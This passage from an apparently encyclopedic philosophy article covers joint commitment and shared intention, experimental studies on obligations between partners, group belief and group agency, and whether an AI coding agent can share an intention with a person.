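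Because these attitudes are out in the open, each person strengthens the other's reliance by keeping to the intention. Alonso argues that this normally creates a moral obligation to protect the other from loss. Each must do their part, warn the other in good time before dropping out, or compensate them. He compares this with promising, which most people think is closely connected to obligation even though a promise made under threat may not bind anyone. A shared intention to rob a bank likewise creates no obligation, but the robbers can still rely on each other and coordinate. Alonso connects obligation to shared intention more closely than Bratman does, because the reliance that normally creates the obligation is part of the shared intention.

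On Alonso's view, Queenie may leave without Rom's agreement if she tells him in time. Gilbert's story can't be used to test this, because Rom has already walked at least half of the road when she stops, and he could be annoyed about the wasted miles. If Queenie instead changed her mind at the garden gate, before he had lost anything, she would still need his agreement on Gilbert's account, but on Alonso's her warning might be enough.

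Rom would probably still expect Queenie to tell him, and perhaps to explain. But "You can't just decide" would sound too strong unless the trip mattered to him or she had promised to come. If that is right, the concurrence criterion is too strict for at least some shared intentions, and Gilbert cannot use it to show that personal intentions are never enough. Queenie would still do wrong to turn back without telling him, but Rom's reliance on her and a moral duty not to let him walk on alone for nothing could explain why.

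## What experiments show about commitment in joint action

How Rom would react at the garden gate is a guess about people, and researchers can test such guesses by asking many of them. Gilbert says that her descriptions rest on "informal observation including self-observation". She also holds that people who share an intention understand what they owe one another, because they take this to be part of sharing an intention. If ordinary people don't connect sharing an intention with owing one another anything, that part of her theory is false, and she can't reply that only philosophers' judgements count. Bratman can disagree with the public more freely, as Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) point out in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*. He starts from a theory of what plans do for one person, and claims only that its extension to two people fits roughly with ordinary talk.

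### Was Olive's answer accurate?

Michael and Butterfill ran three experiments with adults they recruited online. In the first, each of 92 participants read one of three stories in which Olive tells Pam that she and Ned intend to hike to the top of the hill. In one story, this is their plan. In another, both have secretly decided to go only halfway. In the third, they have no joint plan, and Olive is hiking alone and has already decided to stop halfway by the time she comes across Ned. Participants rated on a five-point scale how accurate Olive's answer was and how far the two had a commitment to reach the top.

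| Average rating | Plan unchanged | Both secretly changed their minds | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olive's answer was accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| They have a commitment to reach the top | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |

Gilbert's theory predicts high ratings in the first two columns and lower ones in the third. But participants rated the hikers who had changed their minds much like the pair with no joint plan. The pattern was nearly the same when Michael and Butterfill gave 91 other people a version in which Olive says "We will walk to the top of the hill."

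A third experiment asked 63 people about two tennis players who have decided to play a five-set match. During the second set, each privately decides to stop when it ends, and one of them tells a friend, "We are playing a 5-set match." Participants rated the accuracy of this statement at 3.47, compared with 3.88 when both players still meant to continue, and the difference was not statistically significant. That result fits Gilbert's view, but participants also rated the players' commitment lower when both had changed their minds (2.83 compared with 3.70), which her view gives no reason to expect.

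These results count against the disjunction criterion as a description of how most people judge the hiking case. They may also reflect two meanings of "our intention". Pam wants to know how far the hikers will go, so participants asked whether Olive's answer was "accurate" will naturally think of what Ned and Olive are going to do. The tennis player's remark is about which match the players have started, so it can be accurate even if they won't finish. Michael and Butterfill also caution that both parties had changed their minds in each story, so Gilbert could still be right that *one* party can't end a shared intention alone.

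Their results on obligation are harder to interpret. Participants' ratings of whether Ned and Olive had an obligation to walk to the top did not differ between the three stories, and did not predict how accurate participants thought Olive's answer was. Taken at face value, this contradicts the obligation criterion even in the plainest case of a shared intention. Michael and Butterfill suspect that "obligation" sounded too strong for a casual hike. The question also didn't specify who the obligation was to. A participant could sensibly deny that the pair had any obligation to reach the top and still think that Ned would wrong Olive by disappearing halfway.

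### Giving notice and asking permission

*Normativity in joint action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, 2019) reports six studies of what people think someone must do before leaving. Each study had between 101 and 171 American adults, who answered on scales from 0 to 6. In the first, adapted from an example of Searle's, Will's car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, helps to push for a few seconds and leaves in silence, or says "Here, let me help", pushes for many minutes and then leaves in silence. The median rating of Alexander's obligation to tell Will that he was going was 0 if he had walked past, 4 if he had helped briefly and 3.5 if he had helped for longer. Ratings of his obligation to *help* Will did not differ between the versions, so participants were not simply applying a general duty to help strangers.

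Gomez-Lavin and Rachar then tested Bratman's example of a minimal joint action. Two people spot each other on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street and walk together, chatting, until one leaves at 59th. Bratman thinks it strained to say that either needs the other's permission to leave. Participants thought that the one who left should say so. They were much less sure that the other had a right to "call out" the one who left; the median rating was 1, compared with 0 when the two had only happened to walk side by side. People also treat one person's demand on another as a sign that the two are acting together. When participants read about two men coming out of an elevator, they were more inclined to think the men were together if one had told the other to hurry up.

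Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that most people are "normativists", who take obligations to be part of acting together. But an obligation to give notice is weaker than the concurrence criterion, under which Queenie needs Rom's agreement to leave. So in the 2021 paper they asked 214 adults whether the person who leaves "has to seek permission". Some participants read a new version of the story in which the two walkers exchange promises.

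| Median rating (0 to 6) | Side by side | Chatting | Chatting and laughing | Promising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They were acting together | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| The one who leaves must seek permission | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In a follow-up, 192 adults all read the "chatting" version. Their median rating was 5 for an obligation to give notice and 1 for an obligation to seek permission. Participants who were asked about permission first gave a median of 2 for how far the walkers were acting together, while every other group gave 4. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar think the question made participants notice that the walkers lacked a bond.

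They infer that the duty to seek permission comes from promising and not from acting together. This is awkward for Gilbert, whose argument against Bratman rests partly on the concurrence criterion. She also explains promises as joint commitments, so she would expect a promise and a shared walk to be equally hard to leave. Scanlon's Principle F explains what the walkers owe each other no better, because it too requires consent. Alonso's view, on which a timely warning can be enough, fits the answers best.

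The comparison is flawed, though, because only the walkers in the promising version have settled on a destination. They promise to go as far as 55th Street, and one of them leaves four blocks early. In the other versions, the walkers may, like Patty and Fred, be walking together only for as long as it suits them both, in which case Gilbert would not expect either to need permission to leave. The agreed destination may explain the higher ratings just as well as the promise does. A fairer test would use two people who say "Shall we walk to 55th Street?" and "Sure", without promising anything.

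### Löhr's objections and the replies

In *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, the philosopher Guido Löhr (2022) criticised the wording of the questions. Participants judged whether the walker "should" give notice but whether he "has to" seek permission, and people should do many things that they don't have to do. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar answered with a new study of 101 adults, in which the permission question also used "should". The average rating for the chatting walkers was 0.89, down from 1.48 under the old wording, and for the promising walkers it was 3.42, up from 2.59. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the one for the chatting walkers was in the opposite direction from what Löhr feared.

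Löhr also suggests that participants understood "has to" in a moral sense, and so missed the non-moral obligation Gilbert has in mind. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar reply that they deliberately kept the questions general. They add that Gilbert can't easily use this defence, since she tells similar stories and relies on her readers to recognise the obligation.

A third objection is that people may have to seek permission even when the other person has to grant it. A pupil must ask to go to the toilet, though the teacher would need a very good reason to refuse. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar accept the example but think it helps them. If a pupil walked out without asking and later explained that the answer was bound to be yes, the teacher would not be satisfied. People can evidently tell when asking is required, and they didn't think it was required in the Fifth Avenue case.

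Löhr argues more convincingly that people can ask and agree very subtly. If one walker says "Well, I should get going" and the other nods, it is unclear whether the first has given notice or sought permission. On Gilbert's account this exchange could end a joint commitment, since both have shown that they are ready to end it. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar had already conceded that the line between notifying and asking permission is blurred and needs more research. Some participants who favoured "notifying" may have been imagining such an exchange.

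Bratman could attribute the duty to give notice to politeness. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar respond that if politeness always requires notice from people who act together, then obligations always come with acting together. But Bratman could accept this and still deny that the obligations are part of what acting together is. Michael and Butterfill make the related point that the vignette studies were not designed to distinguish an essential connection from a very common one.

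### Children whose partners stop playing

In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009) had an adult play with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. The adult either agreed with the child to play a game together or joined the child's game uninvited, and then stopped playing. Three-year-olds tried to re-engage her, or waited for her to start again, significantly more often when they had agreed to play together. Two-year-olds showed no such difference.

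Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, tested 36 three-year-olds in Germany with a large puppet. Half of the children said yes when the puppet asked "Will you play with me?" and then worked on a puzzle with her. The others worked on their own puzzle while she did another nearby. Later, on the way to fetch some blocks, the puppet stopped because her cap had fallen off. Of her partners, 67 per cent waited or helped, compared with 20 per cent of the other children. When she knocked a puzzle over, 44 per cent of her partners began to repair it before the experimenter had noticed, and none of the other children did. However, her partners had a selfish reason to help, since the puzzle was theirs too. When she cheated, her partners were as likely to tell on her as the other children were (28 per cent of each group).

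Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017) object that the children in these studies who agreed to play together then did so, while the comparison group did neither. So it is unclear whether the agreement, the playing or both made them more committed. Kanngiesser and colleagues found that three- and five-year-olds kept at a boring cleaning task longer if they had promised an adult they would do it, so an agreement can evidently have an effect without a shared game. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, list this result among the effects of joint commitment, but Seumas Miller could equally attribute it to the agreement.

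Protest might be better evidence, since someone who protests treats the other person as having done wrong. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2017), in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, had 72 pairs of three-year-olds agree to play a game, which then stopped in one of three ways. If the partner deliberately abandoned it, the other child protested and later told on her. If the partner didn't know how to play, the child taught her, and if the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus. The game was ruined each time, so disappointment alone can't explain the different reactions. But every pair had made an agreement, so the study doesn't show whether children would protest less without one. What the children were protesting about is also unclear. BOLD's *Even three-year-olds have a keen sense of fairness* illustrates the finding with the complaint "Hey,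 that's not how the game goes!", which is about the rules of the game, not anything the partner owes.

Children tend to give permission when asked, which makes it difficult to test whether they think permission is required. In the 2019 study, Kachel and colleagues had 144 three- and five-year-olds agree to play a game with a puppet. In one version the puppet asked whether she could stop, and the children agreed. In another she only told them that she was stopping. The children's agreement doesn't show that they thought she had to ask. Evidence for the concurrence criterion would have to come from children who resent being told when they would gladly have agreed if asked, and even they might resent it only because they think it rude not to ask.

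Three-year-olds treat a game differently once they have agreed to play it together. Gilbert would predict this, but so would anyone who thinks it is wrong to raise a person's expectations and then disappoint them, because a puppet who asks a child "Will you play with me?" raises the child's expectations.

### Coordination and commitment without agreement

People also expect commitment where they have seen no agreement. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *Observing Joint Action*, showed participants videos of two people doing a task together, either making separate contributions or coordinating closely. Participants thought the closely coordinated pairs were more likely to resist a tempting alternative and carry on. These results suggest that perceived commitment comes in degrees, whereas joint commitment in Gilbert's sense is either present or absent. Gilbert can answer that the observers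 were more or less confident that a joint commitment existed, and that coordination is reasonable evidence of one. The study measured how long people expected the pairs to continue, not what the partners could demand of each other. Michael and Butterfill report that perceived commitment and perceived obligation diverged in the study.

*Assessing Joint Commitment as a Process in Great Apes* (Heesen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive bonobos and chimpanzees. The apes often looked at each other and exchanged signals before they started and again before they parted, much as people say hello and goodbye. The length of these phases depended more on how socially close the two animals were among bonobos than among chimpanzees. The signals show that apes manage the beginnings and ends of what they do together. They would be expressions of readiness in Gilbert's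 sense only if apes had the concept of joint commitment, and an ape might signal only to avoid startling or offending its partner. These observations therefore favour neither Gilbert's account nor one based on a moral norm about expectations.

### From feeling bound to a non-moral bond

Most of this evidence concerns whether people think partners are bound to each other. Gilbert also claims that the bond is not moral, and only one of the studies bears directly on that claim. In the last of their 2019 experiments, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar described two men breaking into a cash machine at night, one with a crowbar and the other with a bag. Halfway through, the man with the bag leaves. The median rating of his obligation to tell the other was 5, compared with 0 when two strangers were grabbing notes from a machine that had malfunctioned. Participants thought both pairs were doing wrong. Gomez-Lavin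 and Rachar argue that the robber's obligation can't be moral, because his only moral duty is to stop as quickly as possible.

But he could stop at once and say so as he left. Leaving his accomplice to be caught might also seem a small moral wrong within a larger one. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar mention that participants may have been responding to a betrayal of trust, and they did not vary how wrong the act was independently of whether the men were acting together. Nor did they ask whether the man owes it to his accomplice to go on holding the bag, which is the obligation that Gilbert's theory most distinctively implies.

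Surveys can't show directly that the bond is irreducible, because participants have no reason to have a view on whether joint commitments consist of anything simpler. But they can test rival explanations that make different predictions. Suppose Queenie changes her mind at the garden gate, and neither she nor Rom has asked for or given any assurance. Neither reliance nor Principle F gives much reason to think she needs Rom's consent. If most people still thought she needed it, and not merely that she should tell him, Gilbert would have much better evidence for the concurrence criterion than any of these studies provides. Gilbert would still have to argue against Roth, who explains partners' commitments to one another without a joint commitment.

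## Organised groups: beliefs and goals that the members do not hold

Gilbert uses joint commitment to explain group beliefs as well as group actions. Her *Modelling collective belief* (1987) contrasts two views of what people mean when they say that a committee, a company or a government believes something. On the summative view, a committee believes that its budget is too small if most of its members believe this. On Gilbert's view, the committee believes it if the members have jointly accepted it, which she later explained as a joint commitment to believe it as a body. If she is right, a committee can believe something that none of its members believes.

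### Why counting the members' beliefs is not enough

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Gilbert's objections to the summative view with the example of a philosophy department whose members all believe that eating meat is immoral but keep quiet because they fear what colleagues and students would think. It would be odd to say that the department believes it. A defender of the summative view can reply that, to count as the group's, the majority's belief must also be common knowledge within the group.

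Another example, modelled on one of Gilbert's, counters that reply. A company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another to assess its new phone system, and happens to appoint the same people to both. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and this is common knowledge among them. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex is unsuitable while the phone committee has no view about it. Both committees have the same members with the same beliefs, so something else must explain the difference. On Gilbert's account, these people have committed themselves to a view about spandex only in their work on the dress code.

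A committee member who privately likes spandex may say so, but when speaking as a member she has to make clear that this is only her own opinion, or the others could rebuke her. Andersen (2017) points out that such group beliefs arise easily because members can express their readiness for joint commitment tacitly.

These examples show that a widely held belief may not be the group's belief, but they don't show that a group can believe something its members don't. To illustrate that, the encyclopedia describes politicians who vote for an abortion ban because their constituents demand it, though none of them personally favours it. It suggests that people would probably say the politicians, as a group, believe in the ban. But one could equally well say that they voted for something they didn't believe in.

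Gilbert later allowed that her account covers only the central kind of group belief. "Finns believe that saunas are healthy" presumably means that most Finns do, which can be true without any joint commitment. Youssef Aguisoul observes that critics of the summative view usually choose structured groups, such as committees and governments, as examples rather than groups like Finns. He argues that even in the critics' examples, what the group believes is what the majority believes. In *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, Broncano-Berrocal separates this dispute from the one over whether groups' attitudes are beliefs at all.

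### Belief or acceptance?

A lawyer who doubts her client's story can accept it for the purposes of the trial, and build her case on it, without believing it. K. Brad Wray, Anthonie Meijers and Raimo Tuomela think that what Gilbert calls group belief is acceptance of this kind. Gilbert calls them "rejectionists". The encyclopedia lists four differences on which Wray relies:

1. People can accept what they don't believe, but can't believe what they don't accept.
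2. People often accept something because it suits their goals.
3. Someone who believes a claim is disposed to feel that it is true.
4. People can accept a claim at will, but can't believe one at will.

On each count, a committee's view looks more like acceptance than belief. The members can adopt a position because they need one by a deadline, and none of them has to feel that it is true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, directors accept as a board that the company should dismiss 10,000 employees, though they may personally believe that this would be wrong. If such positions were beliefs, groups would often change their beliefs for reasons unrelated to the truth of those beliefs.

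In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), Gilbert objects that the rejectionists work out what belief is by looking only at individuals, and then find that groups don't fit. She argues that an account of belief should start from both, since people ascribe beliefs to groups as readily as to individuals. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, similarly complain that most work in epistemology ignores ascriptions of belief to groups. Deborah Tollefsen, who also thinks that groups have beliefs, adds that our inability to believe at will may be only a fact about human psychology. Wray replies to Gilbert in *What Really Divides Gilbert and the Rejectionists?* that the acceptance view is still viable.

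Gilbert is right that a group's attitude may lack some feature of individual belief and still be a belief. But that leaves open which features are essential, and sensitivity to evidence is a strong candidate. Andersen quotes Gilbert's own observation that a collective belief can stop scientists from pursuing their doubts and incline them to ignore evidence against the group's view. Individuals ignore unwelcome evidence too, so this doesn't rule out collective belief. And people committed to emulating a single believer should presumably respond to evidence as a believer would. A research team that drops its hypothesis after the experiments fail seems to have had a belief, even if its members had to agree to drop it. "Acceptance" better describes the attitude of the politicians who voted for the ban, because they would change their position if they learned that their constituents had changed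 their minds, but not if they learned that the position was mistaken.

### Three travellers and a train

Christian List and Philip Pettit also conclude that groups have attitudes of their own, but they start from the question of how a group must form its judgements to remain coherent over time, rather than from what its members have committed themselves to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version of the problem. Three colleagues on their way to a conference in Chicago have to decide whether to take the train from the airport. They agree that they should take it if and only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough.

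| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe enough? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it quick enough? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it scenic enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we take the train? | No | No | No | No |

Each traveller is consistent, because each rejects one premise and therefore rejects taking the train. But each premise passes by two votes to one, and the three premises together imply that they should take it. The problem can be more extreme in a larger group. If ten people vote on ten premises and each rejects a different one, every premise passes by nine votes to one, but everyone rejects the conclusion.

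Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. If the travellers vote directly on whether to take the train, their decision reflects what they all think but contradicts what they have decided about safety, speed and scenery. If they vote only on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, they take a train that none of them thinks they should take. They could also keep the unanimous "no" and overturn one of their majority votes on a premise. If they required unanimity on every question, they would often decide nothing.

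A different voting rule would not help. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent views the members may have, gives every member equal weight, and decides each question in the same way, from the votes on that question alone. One of Pettit's court cases shows why this is so for three people. A defendant is liable if, and only if, his negligence caused an injury and he had a duty of care. The first judge accepts only that he caused the injury, the second accepts only that he had the duty, and the third accepts both. So exactly two of the three judges support each of these statements:

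- he caused the injury;
- he had a duty of care;
- he is not liable.

If two votes are enough to carry a statement, the court accepts all three, and they contradict one another. If two votes are not enough, the court has to accept the opposite of each, that he did not cause the injury and had no duty but is liable, which is also contradictory. To be sure of consistency, the court has to treat some questions differently from others, for instance by never voting on liability.

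Most groups do not write down their premises as a court does, and members often vote the same way for different reasons. Pettit thinks that these groups face the dilemma anyway, because their decisions accumulate. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants no tax rise, more for defence and cuts elsewhere. Another wants no tax rise, cuts in defence and more spending elsewhere. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's views are consistent, but if the party follows the majority each time, it promises to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

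A party that did this regularly would become a laughing-stock. It could avoid contradiction by dropping an earlier policy whenever a new vote conflicted with it, but then nobody could rely on its announcements. So it must often let its past decisions settle new questions, whatever its members now think. The travellers would be in the same position if they voted on safety on Monday, speed on Tuesday and scenery on Wednesday. By Thursday the group would be on record as accepting every point in favour of the train, though each member still opposed taking it.

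### From consistent judgements to an agent

Pettit infers that a group which keeps its judgements consistent in this way is an agent in its own right. He relies on a functionalist view of agency, which Pauer-Studer (2014) describes as holding that an agent is constituted by a method for turning representations and motivations into actions. On this view, it does not matter what the agent is made of. A group with a suitable procedure forms judgements and goals, revises them when they conflict or the evidence changes, and acts on them. Pettit sees no reason to say that such a group only appears to be an agent.

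Pettit considers several possible reasons to deny that the group is an agent. A remote-controlled robot may only look like an agent, but the group differs from it because nobody outside the group controls the group's judgements. One might also doubt that a group's states have any definite content, but they get their content from the words that the members use to express them. Finally, one might object that counting three travellers and then their group as a fourth agent counts the same people twice. Pettit replies that the group could not exist without its members, but that its attitudes can be very different from theirs.

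He illustrates this with workers who own their company and vote on whether to forgo a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. Their votes have the same pattern as the travellers'. Separate majorities think that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss is bearable, but every worker opposes the sacrifice. After the vote, the chair can announce that the company intends to forgo the rise, although no worker intends it at that moment. The workers form the necessary intentions afterwards, because of what the company has decided.

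This supports Gilbert's disjunction criterion without relying on anyone's intuition about Olive. The support is limited, though, because the workers' intentions soon come to match the company's, which is how the decision gets carried out, while Ned and Olive's personal intentions never come to match their shared one.

One reply is that the members' own attitudes explain everything the group does. Suppose each traveller wants the group to be consistent and therefore intends to go along with whatever the votes on the premises imply. These intentions, together with the votes, explain why all three get on the train. The group's attitude appeared to differ from theirs only because the table left out what they thought about the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a serious worry, but one that depends on a contestable assumption about how to explain a group's rationality.

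Pettit can accept much of the reply. He already holds that the individuals' judgements and the procedure they are disposed to accept together determine what the group judges. He also points out that most members of real organisations endorse the procedure only by neither objecting nor leaving, so a company can be consistent without every employee intending it to be. And an explanation in terms of individuals doesn't always rule out a further agent. It does when a puppeteer intends every movement of a puppet, but none of the travellers favoured the train. The reply therefore doesn't remove the difference between the group's conclusion and the members' conclusions. It does weaken the inference from that difference to a separate mind, since three people following a rule they understand could produce the same result.

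Lars Moen is among the critics who reject that step. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), he disputes List and Pettit's view that some groups really are agents. Elsewhere he argues that they overlook how members may vote strategically, and that treating a group as an agent does not help to predict or explain what it does. The train case shows how strategic voting could happen. A does not want to take the train, and can see that the group will take it if she votes honestly. If she votes that the train isn't safe enough, the group rejects the safety premise by two votes to one and the travellers stay off the train, as they all wanted. B or C could have done the same with a different premise.

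An observer who knew only the group's procedure and the available evidence would then predict the wrong decision. But members vote strategically only if they care more about the result than about giving honest answers, and can guess how the others will vote. Many judges do not put the result first, and few employees of a large company know enough to guess their colleagues' votes. Moen's argument shows that observers need to know something about the members' motives before relying on group-level predictions. This is a real problem for a theory whose main case for group agents is that they are useful in explanation.

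### Hess's corporate agents

Kendy Hess thinks defenders of corporate agency have made it look more mysterious than it is by concentrating on votes and official decisions and saying too little about the people who make up a company. She defended her alternative most recently in 2025, and Pankratz (2026) sets it out in detail in *Grounded Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities*.

For Hess, a company's members are everyone who works within its social structure, including support staff but not outside consultants, however influential. The structure is a network of relationships that steers how members think, communicate and act, partly through unwritten habits. It embodies commitments about what is true and what matters, which together form the point of view from which the company acts, even if no employee fully shares it. For example, a company's handbook might put safety first while its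 managers keep promoting people who cut corners. On Hess's account, the company's real priorities are probably the ones that shape its promotions, though someone who looked only at its official decisions would conclude that it values safety.

Opponents have called corporate agents "ghostly", "magical" and "spooky". The philosopher Manuel Velasquez, a persistent opponent, argues that someone acts only if the intention and the bodily movements that carry it out belong to the same agent. He concludes that because a company has no body, only the people who move theirs on its behalf act. Hess answers that a company does have a body, in a sense. It is a material thing made up of its members, who are spread across many places and held together by their continuing willingness to fill their roles. On this view, part of the company moves when an employee signs a contract in her role.

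This answers the ghost objection but not Velasquez's underlying worry, because an employee, unlike a hand, has intentions of her own. Hess needs to show that the company's intention contributes something that the employee's does not. Pankratz finds a related tension between Hess's claims that a corporate agent is nothing over and above its members and that it is far more autonomous from them than other theories allow. He proposes that the company exists in virtue of its members, much as a statue exists in virtue of an arrangement of clay, while some of its capacities belong only to the organised whole. This makes the two claims consistent, but it does not show that the capacity to intend belongs to the whole, which Velasquez denies.

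### Plural subjects that are not agents, and agents without a plural subject

A group can be a plural subject in Gilbert's sense without being a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, and vice versa. The two are easy to confuse because both can hold views that their members reject.

Once Sue and Jack have agreed to walk together, they are a plural subject. They have no procedure for forming judgements and no past decisions to live up to, and when the walk ends they have nothing left to be consistent about. Pettit makes a similar point against accounts that base collective attitudes on mutual awareness, among which he includes Gilbert's. The members of a group could all understand that the group believes whatever the majority votes for on the day. The group would then have collective beliefs, but those beliefs might contradict one another from week to week, and Pettit would not count the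 group as an agent. On Gilbert's theory, people who are jointly committed to two incompatible beliefs have made a mistake, as an individual can, but they are still a plural subject.

The opposite case is a physics graduate student whose funding comes from the space race but who does not care who wins it. Pettit (2023) counts states among group agents, and the student is doing what this state wants. Yet the student has made no joint commitment with anyone to win the race. If the student left for a better job in another field, colleagues might complain about an unfinished experiment, but it would be strange for a fellow citizen to object that the student was abandoning the race against the Russians.

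Hess might answer that someone who merely receives a government grant is no more a member of the state than a consultant is a member of a company. But the same indifference is common among people who plainly are members. A clerk in the space agency's payroll office may process salaries perfectly for thirty years without caring whether a rocket ever launches. On Pettit's theory, a person can belong to a group agent without sharing its goals. When the clerk's own wishes conflict with the agency's, Pettit thinks the clerk is still a single natural person, who decides whether to act for the agency.

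The clerk is a harder case for Gilbert's theory. Tuomela objected that someone on an assembly line at IBM need not have expressed any readiness to be committed to what IBM believes about its profits. Gilbert has suggested that the directors are jointly committed to the belief, and that a convention makes their belief count as the company's. Since she also explains conventions by joint commitment, the employees would be committed to treating the directors' view as the company's, though not to the view itself. This explanation is plausible for employees who know how the company works and go along with it. In Tuomela's own theory, the members with the authority to decide, whom he calls operative members, jointly accept a view for the group, and the other members ought to go along with it when acting as members.

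A group agent might not even require its leaders to share an intention with anyone else. The reference entry *Group Agency* notes that List and Pettit, in their 2011 book of the same name, allow group agents without a joint intention in some circumstances. A spy network, for example, could be designed so that each agent knows only his own task and one contact. It might gather information, correct its errors and pursue a goal for years without its members ever expressing anything to one another as a whole group.

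Joint commitment may still explain how most group agents begin. Pettit says that a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because only an existing agent seems able to undertake anything. One answer, from Gilbert's theory, is that the travellers can jointly commit themselves to follow the votes on the premises before they have any procedure for reasoning together, just as Gina and Harry committed themselves to a library trip. Bratman could answer instead that each traveller intends that they follow the procedure, partly by way of the others' intentions. So the existence of group agents does not settle the dispute between Gilbert and Bratman.

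The two notions also differ over who can hold the group to its word. Queenie answers to her partner, Rom, while a company also answers to customers, courts and other outsiders. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit argues that in practice only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent, and that every group agent we recognise can make contracts and commitments. He calls such groups persons because they make claims in their own name and others can criticise them for failing to live up to those claims. Nobody can accuse the public of breaking its word in this way, even if an opinion poll finds that it wants both lower taxes and higher spending.

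### Is it like anything to be a company?

Pettit's group persons are "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They perceive and remember only through their members, and they feel nothing. In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), List accepts that groups can be agents but tentatively concludes that they lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be a group.

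His argument draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Through these effects, the whole carries information that the parts do not carry separately. Neurons in a brain influence one another densely and continuously. Colleagues exchange far less information through meetings and messages than the regions of a single brain exchange with one another. The theory also holds that when one system lies inside another, only the more integrated of the two is conscious. If so, a company could be conscious only if it were more integrated than its employees' brains.

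Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists usually grant that aliens with very different bodies could be conscious, even with parts spread out in space, if they processed information and responded to their surroundings in sophisticated enough ways. The United States does both. List can answer that the United States lacks the necessary integration, but only by relying on a theory of consciousness that many researchers reject. Someone who thinks the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness has to say what the United States is missing, which is difficult.

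Philosophers who accept Ludwig's principle that mental states must be connected with consciousness will conclude that, if groups are not conscious, they have no beliefs or intentions. Functionalists such as Pettit reject the principle, as does Hess, who has described corporate agents as nonconscious *moral* agents. Whether the travellers' group literally intends to take the train therefore depends on what intentions are in general, not on any further fact about the travellers.

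Whether a group has moral status, so that others can wrong it, is a separate question from whether it is answerable for what it does. A company may be answerable if it can understand reasons, make decisions and keep its commitments. People already treat companies this way when they sue tobacco firms and not just the individuals who ran them. But if a company is not conscious, its life cannot go well or badly for it. List takes the absence of consciousness to bear on whether groups have moral claims of their own. On this view, dissolving a firm may wrong its employees or creditors but not the firm, and its legal rights must be justified by what they do for people.

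The travellers' case makes it hard to accept the objection that having goals is enough for moral status, whether or not anyone feels anything when those goals are frustrated. By their own procedure, the group has decided to take the train, though all three would rather not. If the group's goal had moral weight of its own, they would have to weigh it against their unanimous wish to do something else. Surely they could share a taxi instead without wronging anyone.

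## Whether AI systems can be parties to shared intentions or form groups with goals

If a company can have goals without feeling anything, perhaps an AI system can too. Having goals wouldn't by itself make the system a party to a shared intention. Sue and Jack share an intention to walk without forming an organised group, and the payroll clerk works for an organised group without sharing its goals. So three questions about AI need separate answers: whether an AI system can share an intention with a person, whether several AI systems can have a goal together, and whether an organisation that includes AI systems can be an agent.

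### Writing a program with an AI agent

Suppose Tessa is working with an AI agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and work for hours without further instructions. On Monday she types, "Let's build a booking system for the clinic by Friday. Could you do the web pages while I do the database?" The agent answers "Sure" and writes a plan into a file, which it rereads at the start of each day. On Wednesday, Tessa renames a column in the database, and the agent changes its pages to match. When she gets stuck on a query, it drafts one for her. Do Tessa and the agent share an intention to build the system?

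Bratman's theory is the most favorable to the agent, because he describes intentions by their role in planning. The agent has a partial plan, fills in the details in time and avoids steps that would conflict with it. It is harder to say whether the plan is stable. The file survives from one day to the next, but that isn't enough to make the plan the agent's own. Nora's plan to go to Boston is hers because she treats the trip as settled, not because she wrote it in a diary. If the agent abandoned the booking system as soon as a stray comment in the code suggested another project, the file would record Tessa's intention, not the agent's. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) adds that writing a goal down doesn't ensure that everyone interprets it compatibly. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses whether language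 models contain internal representations that direct what they do, as intentions do, rather than ones that are merely like beliefs.

Bratman also requires the agent to intend that *they* build the system, partly through Tessa's own intention. An agent whose only goal was to do whatever Tessa typed would not meet this condition, though it might behave the same way for days. The difference might show if, late on Thursday, she asked for a change that would make Friday's deadline impossible to meet. An agent that intended the two of them to finish would point out the conflict. An obedient assistant might also point it out, so doing so would not prove a shared intention, but silence would count against one.

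If the agent stopped working for good, Tessa would probably start another and carry on with the booking system, but she would no longer be building it together with this agent. Her willingness to replace the agent therefore doesn't show that she fails Bratman's fourth condition, which requires her intention to depend on the agent's. Bratman also claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so a pair that fails one of them might still share an intention.

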